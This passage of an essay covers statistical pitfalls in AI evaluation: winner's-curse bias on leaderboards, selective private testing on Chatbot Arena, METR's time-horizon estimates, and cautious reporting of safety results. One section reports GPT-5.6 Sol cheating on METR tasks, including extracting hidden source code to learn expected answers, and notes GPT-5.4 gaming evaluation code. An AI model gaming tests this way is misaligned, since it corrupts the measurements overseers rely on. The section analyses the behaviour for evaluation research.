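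Selecting which benchmarks to report has a similar effect. Suppose two equally good models take 20 independent benchmarks, and the standard error of the difference is 3 points on each. Each model will come out ahead on about ten. If one developer publishes only the results where its model won, the published leads will average 2.4 points, and the largest lead will be 5.6 points on average.

A new record on a public leaderboard is the highest score so far, so it is usually too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the excess in the top score on 14 benchmarks. It ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was more than one point on half of them. The largest excess was on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50 tasks and 81 models. Correcting for it reduced the top score from 86.8% to 82.9%.

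On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. Both used the same model, Claude 4.5 Opus, in different harnesses. Xu and colleagues estimate that this top score is 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Comparing the rises with 0.9 points is only a rough test, because each previous record was also a winner and probably too high itself. A paired comparison of the old and new entries would be more direct, but by Wang's rule its standard error would be about 1.8 points, so a lead of 0.8 would still be well within the noise.

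To estimate the excess, Xu and colleagues repeatedly draw a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark, with replacement, and rank all the models on it. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, each draw has 268. They record how far the winner's score on the draw exceeds its score on the full benchmark, average this over thousands of draws, and scale the average down to the noise level of the full benchmark. Drawing whole tasks preserves the correlation between models. The draws are smaller than the benchmark because an ordinary bootstrap treats every observed gap as real, even those that noise creates between equally good models.

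### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selection is hardest to correct for when readers don't know how many candidates there were. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

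Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million such contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected a random sample of contests from January to March 2025 to identify unreleased models entered under aliases. Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had tested 10. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories. Providers were allowed to test many variants and publish only the best score.

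Singh and colleagues simulated how much a provider could gain by publishing only its highest-scoring variant when its variants average 1200. Their paper gives two different results, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In an experiment on the leaderboard itself, two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

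Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the intervals for the two identical copies overlap.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a gain. If the variants differ in quality, picking the best one produces a better model as well as a luckier score, and Arena argues that helping providers find their best model is a good thing. The simulation mixes these two effects, so the scores of the identical copies are a better guide to luck alone. Their intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical variants with similar numbers of votes would score about 21 points too high. With 3,000 votes each, the standard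 error would be roughly 6 points, and the best of 50 would score about 14 points too high, close to Arena's figure. The identical copies' intervals overlap, so the 17-point gap between them could be noise, but a provider who can publish the higher score and withhold the lower one still benefits from it.

New votes reduce the bias only gradually if the old ones still count. An excess of 11 points after 3,000 votes would shrink to 6.6 points after 2,000 more. For providers that tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 votes from after its release. Using only votes cast after the model was chosen would remove the selection bias at once.

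The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, claim that only some providers knew about private testing. Arena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to everyone. Singh and colleagues also warn that the contests give large providers more data to train on. In their experiment, training a model on a higher share of Arena data raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge and isn't representative of the leaderboard.

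The Llama 4 score also came from a customized version of the model, so more votes would not have made it a score for the standard version. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

### Testing the winner again

The most direct remedy is to choose a system using one set of tasks and report its score on another. The new tasks played no part in choosing the winner, so its score on them is unbiased. Rerunning the winner on the old tasks removes only the luck of the original attempts, because it keeps any advantage it had from those particular tasks.

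If no new tasks are available, the evaluator can choose the winner on half the benchmark and score it on the other half, but this makes the score noisier. At a score of 79%, the standard error is 1.8 points with 500 tasks and 2.6 with 250. If the winner's score on all 500 tasks were 0.9 points too high on average, its typical error would be about 2.0 points, so it would be more accurate than the unbiased score from 250 tasks. Choosing on only half the tasks also makes the evaluator more likely to pick the wrong system.

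Xu and colleagues' correction uses all the tasks. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, it cut the winner's average excess from 1.41 to 0.21 points and the typical error from 1.97 to 1.55. They also tested it on real data by choosing winners on half of each benchmark and scoring them on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the average size of the bias fell from 2.4 to 0.7 points. But the correction can subtract too much when there is a clear winner. In an example with two models 10 points apart, it subtracted 0.18 points when the true excess was less than 0.01. It also can't account for undisclosed variants.

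For prompt search, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating how well the search procedure would do on average if someone ran it again and used its chosen prompt on new tasks, rather than how well the winning prompt did. The method takes a fixed shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a separate set of tasks in two. One part determines how much weight each prompt gets, and the other supplies the scores. The resulting intervals include the uncertainty from the selection.

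However, the reported number depends heavily on the weights. With the setting in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, a prompt that scores 75% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 65%, so the reported number is close to the average for the shortlist. That average may be well below the performance of the prompt that a developer would use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two targets can differ.

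### Disclosure, shrinkage and wider intervals

When a second test isn't possible, readers at least need to know how many variants the developer tried. They can then use the first table to find the most the score could be too high on average, since real differences between variants and shared luck both reduce the error. For 20 variants and a standard error of 3 points, that maximum is 5.6 points. Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every variant's score and setting a public limit on private tests, such as three at a time. The limit alone wouldn't eliminate the problem, because the best score from three identical variants is still 0.85 standard errors too high on average.

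Developers can also easily undercount the variants they tried. A developer who tried 20 prompts on each of five checkpoints may count only five variants instead of 100. The full list of scores is more useful than a count because it shows how much the variants differ, which readers need to know to apply shrinkage.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian shrinkage, which they call "disciplined skepticism". If the prior is right, the shrunken estimate needs no further correction for selection. For example, if all the models have the same true score, the spread τ is zero, so the formula gives every model the group average and the winner's excess disappears. But if most published scores are winners, their average is too high, which makes them a poor source for the prior.

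Evaluators can also widen the intervals. With 10 independent models, intervals of ±2.8 standard errors instead of ±1.96 have a 95% chance of all containing their true scores, so the winner's interval is valid however the evaluator chose it. At a standard error of 3 points, the margin grows from ±5.9 to ±8.4, and the interval is still centred on a score that is too high. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, developed intervals for a target chosen by optimisation. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compared several corrections and found that the best one depends on how far apart the candidates are. Cross-fitting, which rotates the parts of the data used for selection and estimation, worked best for similar candidates, while resampling methods often had low mean squared error when the differences were moderate. Evaluators don't know the true differences in advance, so they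 can't easily pick the best correction for a given leaderboard.

### Intervals for ranks

Many readers look only at a model's rank. A rank interval gives the best and worst ranks compatible with the data. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) constructs this interval by testing every pair of models. If two of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and nine are significantly worse, its rank is between 3 and 6. The tests have to be stricter than usual because there are so many of them.

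Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions. They used 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated each model's 570,000 answers as independent, the ranking was clear. When they used subjects as the units, which is appropriate for a claim about other subjects, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. The ranking was clear again with prompt wordings as the units, so the choice of subjects mattered more than the wording. Even a clear ranking may rest on differences too small to matter in practice. When they required a difference of at least two points, the intervals overlapped for all three kinds of unit.

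These intervals are valid for each model separately, but not for a model chosen because it scored highest. To be valid for that model too, the intervals must all be correct at once with 95% probability, which makes them wider.

According to *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (2024), Chatbot Arena's default rank for a model was one plus the number of models statistically better than it, so several models could share first place. This rank is only the best end of the model's rank interval. It favours models with few votes, because their scores are noisier and it is harder to show that other models are better.

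Tiers are easier to read than a separate interval for each model. Xu and colleagues go down the leaderboard, adding models to a tier as long as all their rank intervals share at least one position. With 80% intervals, the top tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 of the 173 entries. The two leaders each came first in about 30% of the resampled rankings, and the third entry in 26%. The top tier grows to 24 entries with 95% intervals and 29 with 99%, so the boundary between tiers depends partly on the chosen interval level. Two models on opposite sides of a boundary may be just as hard to tell apart as two in the same tier.

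*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, also groups models that are statistically indistinguishable from the best into a top tier. It tested 39 models on tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions in German. *MÖVE* reports that public bodies often choose models based on media coverage or country of origin. A top tier suits these buyers because they can choose among its models on other grounds. The benchmark also covers energy use and transparency, and a buyer who insisted on the highest score might give up a real advantage on one of these for a lead that is only noise.

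### When the maximum is the target

For dangerous capabilities, there is a good argument for reporting the best result. An evaluator who wants to know what a model could do in the hands of a skilled attacker should try many prompts and harnesses and use the one that works best, because an average over mediocre set-ups wouldn't measure what such an attacker could achieve. This justifies looking for the best set-up, but the score that identified it is still partly due to luck.

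Suppose an evaluator tries 20 set-ups whose true success rates average 40%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and measures each with an independent standard error of 3 points. The highest observed rate will average 49.3%, or 9.3 points above the mean. By the formula for the real share of a winner's advantage, 64% of that lead, about 6 points, is real and the other 3.4 points are luck. The chosen set-up would therefore score about 46% on new tasks. The best of the 20 has a true rate of about 47.5% on average, but the evaluator doesn't always pick it. On average, then, the observed maximum overstates even the best set-up's true rate, while a new test of the chosen set-up slightly understates it. Testing the top few set-ups again would narrow the gap between the chosen set-up and the best one. An untried set-up might do better still, but the luck in the maximum doesn't measure this under-elicitation.

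If the set-ups' true rates have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the highest observed rate will still be 5.9 points above the mean, but only 0.6 points of that will be real.

An attacker who can keep trying benefits from some luck, but the right measure of that benefit is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The highest average score among 20 set-ups doesn't estimate pass@k. It also includes luck in which tasks the evaluator drew, which doesn't help an attacker with a different target.

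The excess in the highest score is a poor safety margin, even though underestimating a danger can be worse than overestimating it. Its size depends on the size of the test rather than on the danger, so a more careful evaluation with more tasks has a smaller margin. With 20 equally good set-ups that succeed half the time, and independent errors, the excess would average about 9 points on 100 tasks and 2 points on 2,000.

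## METR's time horizon as a worked case

METR's time horizon is one of the most widely quoted results in AI evaluation, and most of the choices described so far affect it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In December 2025, METR estimated this at 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR calculates the figure from pass/fail results using a statistical model, a set of weights and a collection of human completion times. People inside and outside METR have since tried changing each of these.

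### From pass/fail results to hours

The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean time of their successful attempts as each task's length, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it usually asks an expert to estimate the length. Each AI model attempts every task multiple times, typically six or eight, and each attempt passes or fails.

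METR assumes that the chance of success on a task of length t follows a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p = 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h / 4^(1/β).

METR finds, separately for each AI model, the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. Dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

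METR computes the interval with a bootstrap that draws task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and recomputes the weights and the curve each time. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. This procedure treats the tasks as a sample from a wider population and allows for clusters of related tasks. But it keeps the human times, the shape of the curve and the scoring rules fixed, so the interval doesn't cover errors in any of those.

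The fitted curve's slope affects the headline 50% horizon more than readers may expect. METR's first results for Claude Opus 4.5 were a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which imply a slope of 0.58. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizons were 173 and 32 minutes, which imply a slope of 0.82. Both curves give about a 70% chance of success on a one-hour task. Opus 4.5 has a much longer 50% horizon and a shorter 80% horizon because its curve is flatter. With only two parameters, the curve can't fit short and long tasks separately, so METR cautions that better results on tasks near the 20% horizon can lower the 80% horizon.

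### An interval that reached 20 hours

The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate was 2.7 times the lower end, and the upper end was 4.2 times the estimate. The interval extended further above the estimate because the suite then had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. If a resampled suite happened to include the long tasks that the model could do, little kept the curve from extending to much longer tasks.

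METR said it doubted that the upper end reflected the model's real capabilities and would be surprised by a true horizon above 20 hours. This seems to conflict little with the interval, since only about 2.5% of the bootstrap horizons were above 20 hours 25 minutes. But METR also drew on information that the interval left out, such as its experience with the model and the model's results on tasks outside the suite and on other benchmarks.

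A Bayesian would have expressed this information as a prior and calculated a narrower interval. METR instead put the judgement in a sentence beside the measured result, so readers could tell the two apart. But readers can't combine a verbal judgement with the data, because they don't know, for example, whether METR would also have been surprised by 12 hours.

One of the original METR paper's main authors later wrote in a METR note that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but he still sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

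Small differences in pass rate produce large differences in time horizon. A comment under *How to game the METR plot*, a critical analysis of the measure, gives overall pass rates of 75% for Opus 4.5 and 70% for GPT-5, whose horizon was about half as long. For comparison, a 70% score on 170 independent pass/fail tasks has a standard error of 3.5 points. According to the analysis, only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models improved during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks, but its estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all of the roughly six tasks that take two to four hours.

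METR's enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 320 minutes on this suite, while the upper end of the interval fell to about 12 hours. That supports METR's doubts about the old upper end, although the new suite shares many tasks with the old one. METR notes that people had completed only five of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

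A few tasks can still change the result for a leading model. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon in March 2026, scored 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite but 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. METR attributed the difference mostly to RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had pass rates between 0% and 50%, while Opus 4.6 had pass rates between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, so the improvement may well be real, but the full-suite estimate depends heavily on a few tasks.

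### A penalty that pulled slopes toward zero

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software chose h and β by maximising 10 times the log-likelihood minus β², rather than the log-likelihood alone. Subtracting β² is a form of shrinkage, a type of penalty statisticians often use to stabilise noisy estimates. Here it pulled every slope toward zero, which METR describes as a modelling mistake.

Suppose a model passes 70% of two-hour tasks, and the data determine this point on the curve well. With a slope of 0.7, its 50% horizon is 6.7 hours and its 80% horizon is 56 minutes. If a penalty reduces the slope to 0.6, the flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the 50% horizon rises to 8.2 hours, while the 80% horizon falls to 49 minutes. For a weaker model that passes 30% of two-hour tasks, the same change lowers the 50% horizon from 36 to 29 minutes.

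METR found the same pattern in its results. The penalty had tended to make the 50% horizons of weak models too short, and removing it lowered those of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had therefore exaggerated both the latest horizons and the progress from weak to strong models. The intervals did not reflect this bias, because every bootstrap fit used the same penalty.

Without the penalty, the slope is still sensitive to tasks that should have little bearing on the horizon. In one test, METR's analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This is strictly better than its real performance, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve assigns success rates close to 100% to very easy tasks, so even a few failures there flatten the whole fitted curve. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and reached 50% at a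 shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

The analyst then compared several ways of fitting the curve by how well they predicted unseen tasks. For each combination of AI model and task family, the analyst left out the model's results on that family, refitted the curve and predicted the missing results. Using a single slope for all AI models gave the best predictions on both measures of error. The analyst had first tried pulling each model's slope toward the average, and the predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, all the way to a single shared slope.

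The old penalty and the common slope are both forms of shrinkage, the first toward a slope of zero and the second toward the average slope. A slope of zero would mean that an AI model is as likely to succeed at a 20-hour task as at a one-minute task, which is implausible. The average slope is a reasonable guess for a model whose own slope is hard to measure. Shrinkage usually improves accuracy, but an evaluator who uses it still has to check whether the value it shrinks toward is plausible, and software often shrinks toward zero by default.

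Using the common slope lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to about 8 hours 20 minutes, but the lower figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth. The old penalised fit predicted the held-out tasks about as well as the corrected one, even though their 50% horizons differed by up to 20%. Most of the tasks are much shorter than eight hours, so a method can predict them well and still give the wrong point at which a strong model's curve crosses 50%. The common slope is also biased for any model whose success really falls off more slowly, as may be true of Opus 4.5.

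### How long the tasks take people

The human times are noisy too. METR's analyst estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates made without timing are within a factor of 4. The longest listed times are likely to be overestimates, for the same reason that the highest score on a leaderboard is. If a model passes a task that is listed at 16 hours but really takes 8, its horizon will be overestimated.

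The analyst corrected for this with SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). Since the noise in the recorded task lengths can't be removed, this method involves adding more noise, measuring the effect, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The analyst generated 200 datasets at each of several levels of extra noise and refitted the curve to each dataset. For Opus 4.6, doubling the variance of the noise multiplied the average 50% horizon by about 1.57. Assuming that removing the original noise would divide the horizon by the same factor, the corrected estimate is 7 hours 38 minutes, down from 11 hours 59 minutes.

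METR did not adopt the correction, and its analyst gave good reasons for caution. The method extrapolates from datasets with added noise to one with no noise, where there are no observations. The effect of the added noise also ranged from no change to a 150% increase, so the right reduction could be anything from zero to 60%. A cruder check, which capped every task length at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

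After the correction, four ways of fitting the curve gave horizons for Opus 4.6 between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, a narrower range than before. This is mildly reassuring about the choice of curve, but it doesn't help establish the size of the correction, because all four fits relied on the same assumptions about the noise.

Another known error works in the opposite direction. METR uses only successful human attempts to measure task length, but someone giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had left them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, though it agrees that including them would increase the measured task lengths.

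Multiplying the two corrections together would put Opus 4.6's time horizon between 9.8 and 11.3 hours, not far from the uncorrected 12. This is a rough calculation, since the corrections come from different analyses and may overlap. But it shows that when several errors partly cancel, correcting only the one that is easiest to model can make an estimate less accurate.

Other choices concern what "human time" should mean. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, and the arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher. Its contractors know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day, so an experienced employee would often be faster. More data would not settle whether the horizon should describe the contractor or the experienced employee.

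### Re-estimates from other benchmarks

Some outsiders tried to get a more accurate figure by using other results, as shrinkage estimators do. When METR published its estimate of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that the true value was probably between 190 and 210 minutes. The commenter measured how fast Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models had improved on several benchmarks and assumed that the Opus models had improved at the same rate. Compared with that trend, Opus 4.5 was 1.3 months ahead on an index of many benchmarks, about a week behind on a programming benchmark, and 4.5 months ahead on METR's 50% horizon, which looked like luck.

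This suspicion was sensible, but the new suite gave 320 minutes. The March correction later lowered recent horizons by at most 20%, so the corrected value is at least 256 minutes. The commenter's range is still below that, but inside the new interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

The new suite shares many tasks with the original, so it is not an independent test. METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised 53, which left 102 of the new suite's 228 tasks unchanged. If the original choice of tasks happened to favor Opus 4.5, much of that advantage would have carried over. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence against the lower estimate.

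The commenter also gave METR's measurement very little weight. The first interval implies a standard error of about a factor of 1.85. Suppose the other benchmarks predict 200 minutes with a standard error of a factor of 1.5. On a log scale, the shrinkage formula then gives METR's result a weight of 0.3, and the combined estimate is about 223 minutes. If the prediction were less reliable, the estimate would be closer to METR's 289 minutes. The calculation depends on an assumed error for the prediction, which is hard to estimate because few models have both kinds of result.

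A forecast of Opus 4.6's time horizon had similar difficulties. Its author extended an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one ability score, and used eight models with known horizons to convert that score into hours. Opus 4.6 came out far ahead on the index, mainly because of one very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The author suspected that Anthropic had published its most flattering results and guessed 8.7 hours instead. The author's Twitter followers had predicted 7.9 on average. After results for Gemini 3.1 Pro were added, ARC-AGI-2 counted as less difficult in the refitted index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6.

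METR's corrected figure for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. The author's guess was 27% below that, and the followers' was 34% below. But if the correction for noisy task lengths is right, the followers' prediction was within about 4% of the true horizon. METR's figure has errors of its own, so it can show who better predicted METR's next result but not who was closer to the true horizon.

### Growth rates and growth curves

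The trend in horizons is more robust than any single horizon. An error that makes every horizon 30% too long has no effect on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty about human times widened the intervals for individual models by 14%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%.

Errors that differ between old and new models change the trend. For instance, the SIMEX correction reduces the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36% but has little effect on models before Opus 4.5. If horizons double every four months, that reduction equals about two and a half months of progress. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, even before the March correction. Most of the long tasks have no human times, so their lengths are estimated, and a systematic error in those estimates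 could make recent progress look faster or slower than it was.

The data tell us much less about the shape of the growth curve. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* refitted METR's results with a Bayesian model of abilities and task difficulties, similar to NIST's mixed model. It tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time, and all four fitted the existing data about equally well. A straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon, gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1.

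The forecasts from these curves soon diverge. The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach one month of human work and when it would reach 125 years. The longer threshold is relevant to some forecasts of when AI could automate programming.

| Growth of ability | One month: average forecast | 125 years: average forecast | 125 years: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
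| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |

The fourth curve levels off and almost never reaches either threshold. Each interval is calculated as if its curve were correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. A forecaster who reports only the straight line would give a range just over two years wide for the 125-year threshold, although the data are also compatible with reaching it in 2028 or never. METR prefers the exponential trend because it fitted the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend in the horizon itself. That fit is a fair reason to use the exponential trend as the default, but it is weaker evidence about the next five years.

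The refit also started a dispute about 80% horizons. Suppose half of all one-hour tasks are easy for a model, with a 98% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The model would succeed 74% of the time on a randomly chosen one-hour task, but 88% of the time on one of average difficulty, halfway between the two in log-odds. One hour is therefore within the model's 80% horizon if the horizon is defined by tasks of average difficulty, but beyond it if defined by randomly chosen tasks.

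The refit gave a model that was probably Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones, while METR had reported 42 minutes. The original post claimed that METR had reported the horizon for typical tasks and so overstated the practical horizon about tenfold. METR staff replied that their curve is closer to the horizon for random tasks, because they fit it to easy and hard tasks together. The refit's author then withdrew the claim that METR's method measures the horizon for typical tasks.

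A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model that also estimated the horizon for random tasks. Its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's, while the refit's were several times shorter. The statistician suggested that the refit had treated some of the errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The two analyses produced different answers, even though both were Bayesian and estimated the same quantity, because they handled the noise in human times differently.

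### Longer tasks and other kinds of work

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it was using then. Its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

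With longer tasks, the estimate depends less on extending a curve beyond the data. But timing people on week-long tasks is expensive, so errors in the human times will probably remain a problem.

Adding more tasks of the same kind also wouldn't show how well the results carry over to other work. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's benchmark and forecasts based on it greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest. Those data describe a different population of tasks, so each measurement could be correct for the tasks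 it covers.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

For one model, the rule for scoring attempts mattered more than all the sampling noise. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

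| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, while the upper end of the interval under the standard rule is 8 times its lower end. Both alternative estimates are above that interval. Running more attempts on more tasks would narrow each interval but would not make the three estimates agree.

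Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task within the rules, while counting it as success measures how often it passes the grader by any means, including by finding flaws in the test. The two results can serve as limits on how well the model could have done without cheating, because the attempts that involved cheating might otherwise all have failed or all have succeeded. For this model, the limits are too far apart to be much use.

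Discarding the attempts is neutral only if cheating is unrelated to the difficulty of the task. If the model cheats mostly when it can't find a legitimate solution, discarding those attempts removes likely failures and makes the estimated horizon too long. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

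In an earlier, milder case, GPT-5.4 had a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits counted as successes, according to Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article. The two horizons differ by a factor of 2.3, about the size of the usual sampling error in each direction.

METR considered none of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement, so it turned to other evidence, as it had with Opus 4.5. Benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend led it to believe that the model was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A clearer instruction not to exploit the test could therefore raise the horizon under the standard rule without changing the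 model's ability.

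## Summarising safety results

METR could publish three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and endorse none of them, but a developer has to use test results to decide whether to release a model. When a test measures something dangerous, such as the ability to break into computer networks, an estimate that is too low can do far more harm than one that is too high. Choosing an estimate because it is unbiased or has the smallest mean squared error doesn't account for this difference. Underestimates and overestimates cancel out on average under an unbiased rule, and mean squared error counts a 5-point error the same in either direction.

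### When a missed danger costs more

Suppose a model succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts at a simulated attack. The unbiased estimate of its success rate is 30%. With a uniform prior, the posterior distribution of the true rate is Beta(13, 29), and its mean, 31%, is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error.

Now suppose that each point of underestimation costs r times as much as a point of overestimation. Let a be the reported number and F(a) the probability that the true rate is below it. If we raise a slightly, the cost rises by one unit per point when the true rate is below a, and falls by r units per point when the true rate is above it. Raising a is therefore worthwhile as long as r × (1 − F(a)) is larger than F(a). The two are equal when

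F(a) = r/(r + 1),

so the best single number is the r/(r + 1) quantile of the plausible values. With equal costs, this is the median, which is also 31% here. For r = 9 it is the 90th percentile, or 40%, and for r = 99 it is the 99th percentile, or 48%. If r is 9 and the plausible values follow a bell curve, reporting the 90th percentile instead of the mean cuts the expected cost by more than half.

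When higher values are safer, as with the share of harmful requests a model refuses, the cautious number is at the low end of the distribution (the 10th percentile for r = 9).

The rule assumes that the harm grows in proportion to the error, but many safety decisions are yes-or-no. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if the model's success rate is above 35%, and that wrongly leaving them out is r times as bad as wrongly adding them. The developer should then add them whenever the probability that the rate is above 35% exceeds 1/(r + 1), which is the same as checking whether the r/(r + 1) quantile is above 35%. After 12 successes in 40 attempts, that probability is about 28%. If r = 9, the developer should add safeguards at any probability above 10%, so they are needed here even though the best estimate of the success rate is below 35%.

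### Keeping the estimate and the margin apart

An evaluator who reports only the 40% has chosen a value of r for everyone else, and readers can't tell from that number that a choice was made. This is a policy choice that statistics can't settle, because r depends on how bad an attack would be and how much harm a false alarm would do, for instance by delaying a useful model or keeping it from people who defend networks.

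Hidden margins also add up. An executive who takes the 40% for a plain estimate may add a margin to it, and a regulator may then add another. If all three use the 90th percentile and the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the final number is 3.8 standard errors above the unbiased estimate. That number would be right only if underestimating were more than 16,000 times as bad as overestimating, and none of them believes that.

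Publishing the estimate and the margin separately avoids this. The evaluator could write that the model succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts, that the best estimate is 31%, and that the planning figure is 40% because the evaluator treats an underestimate as nine times as bad as an overestimate of the same size. A reader who uses another value of r can calculate a different planning figure from the counts. The margin also shrinks as evidence accumulates. With 120 successes in 400 attempts, the planning figure, which is the 90th percentile, would be 33%.

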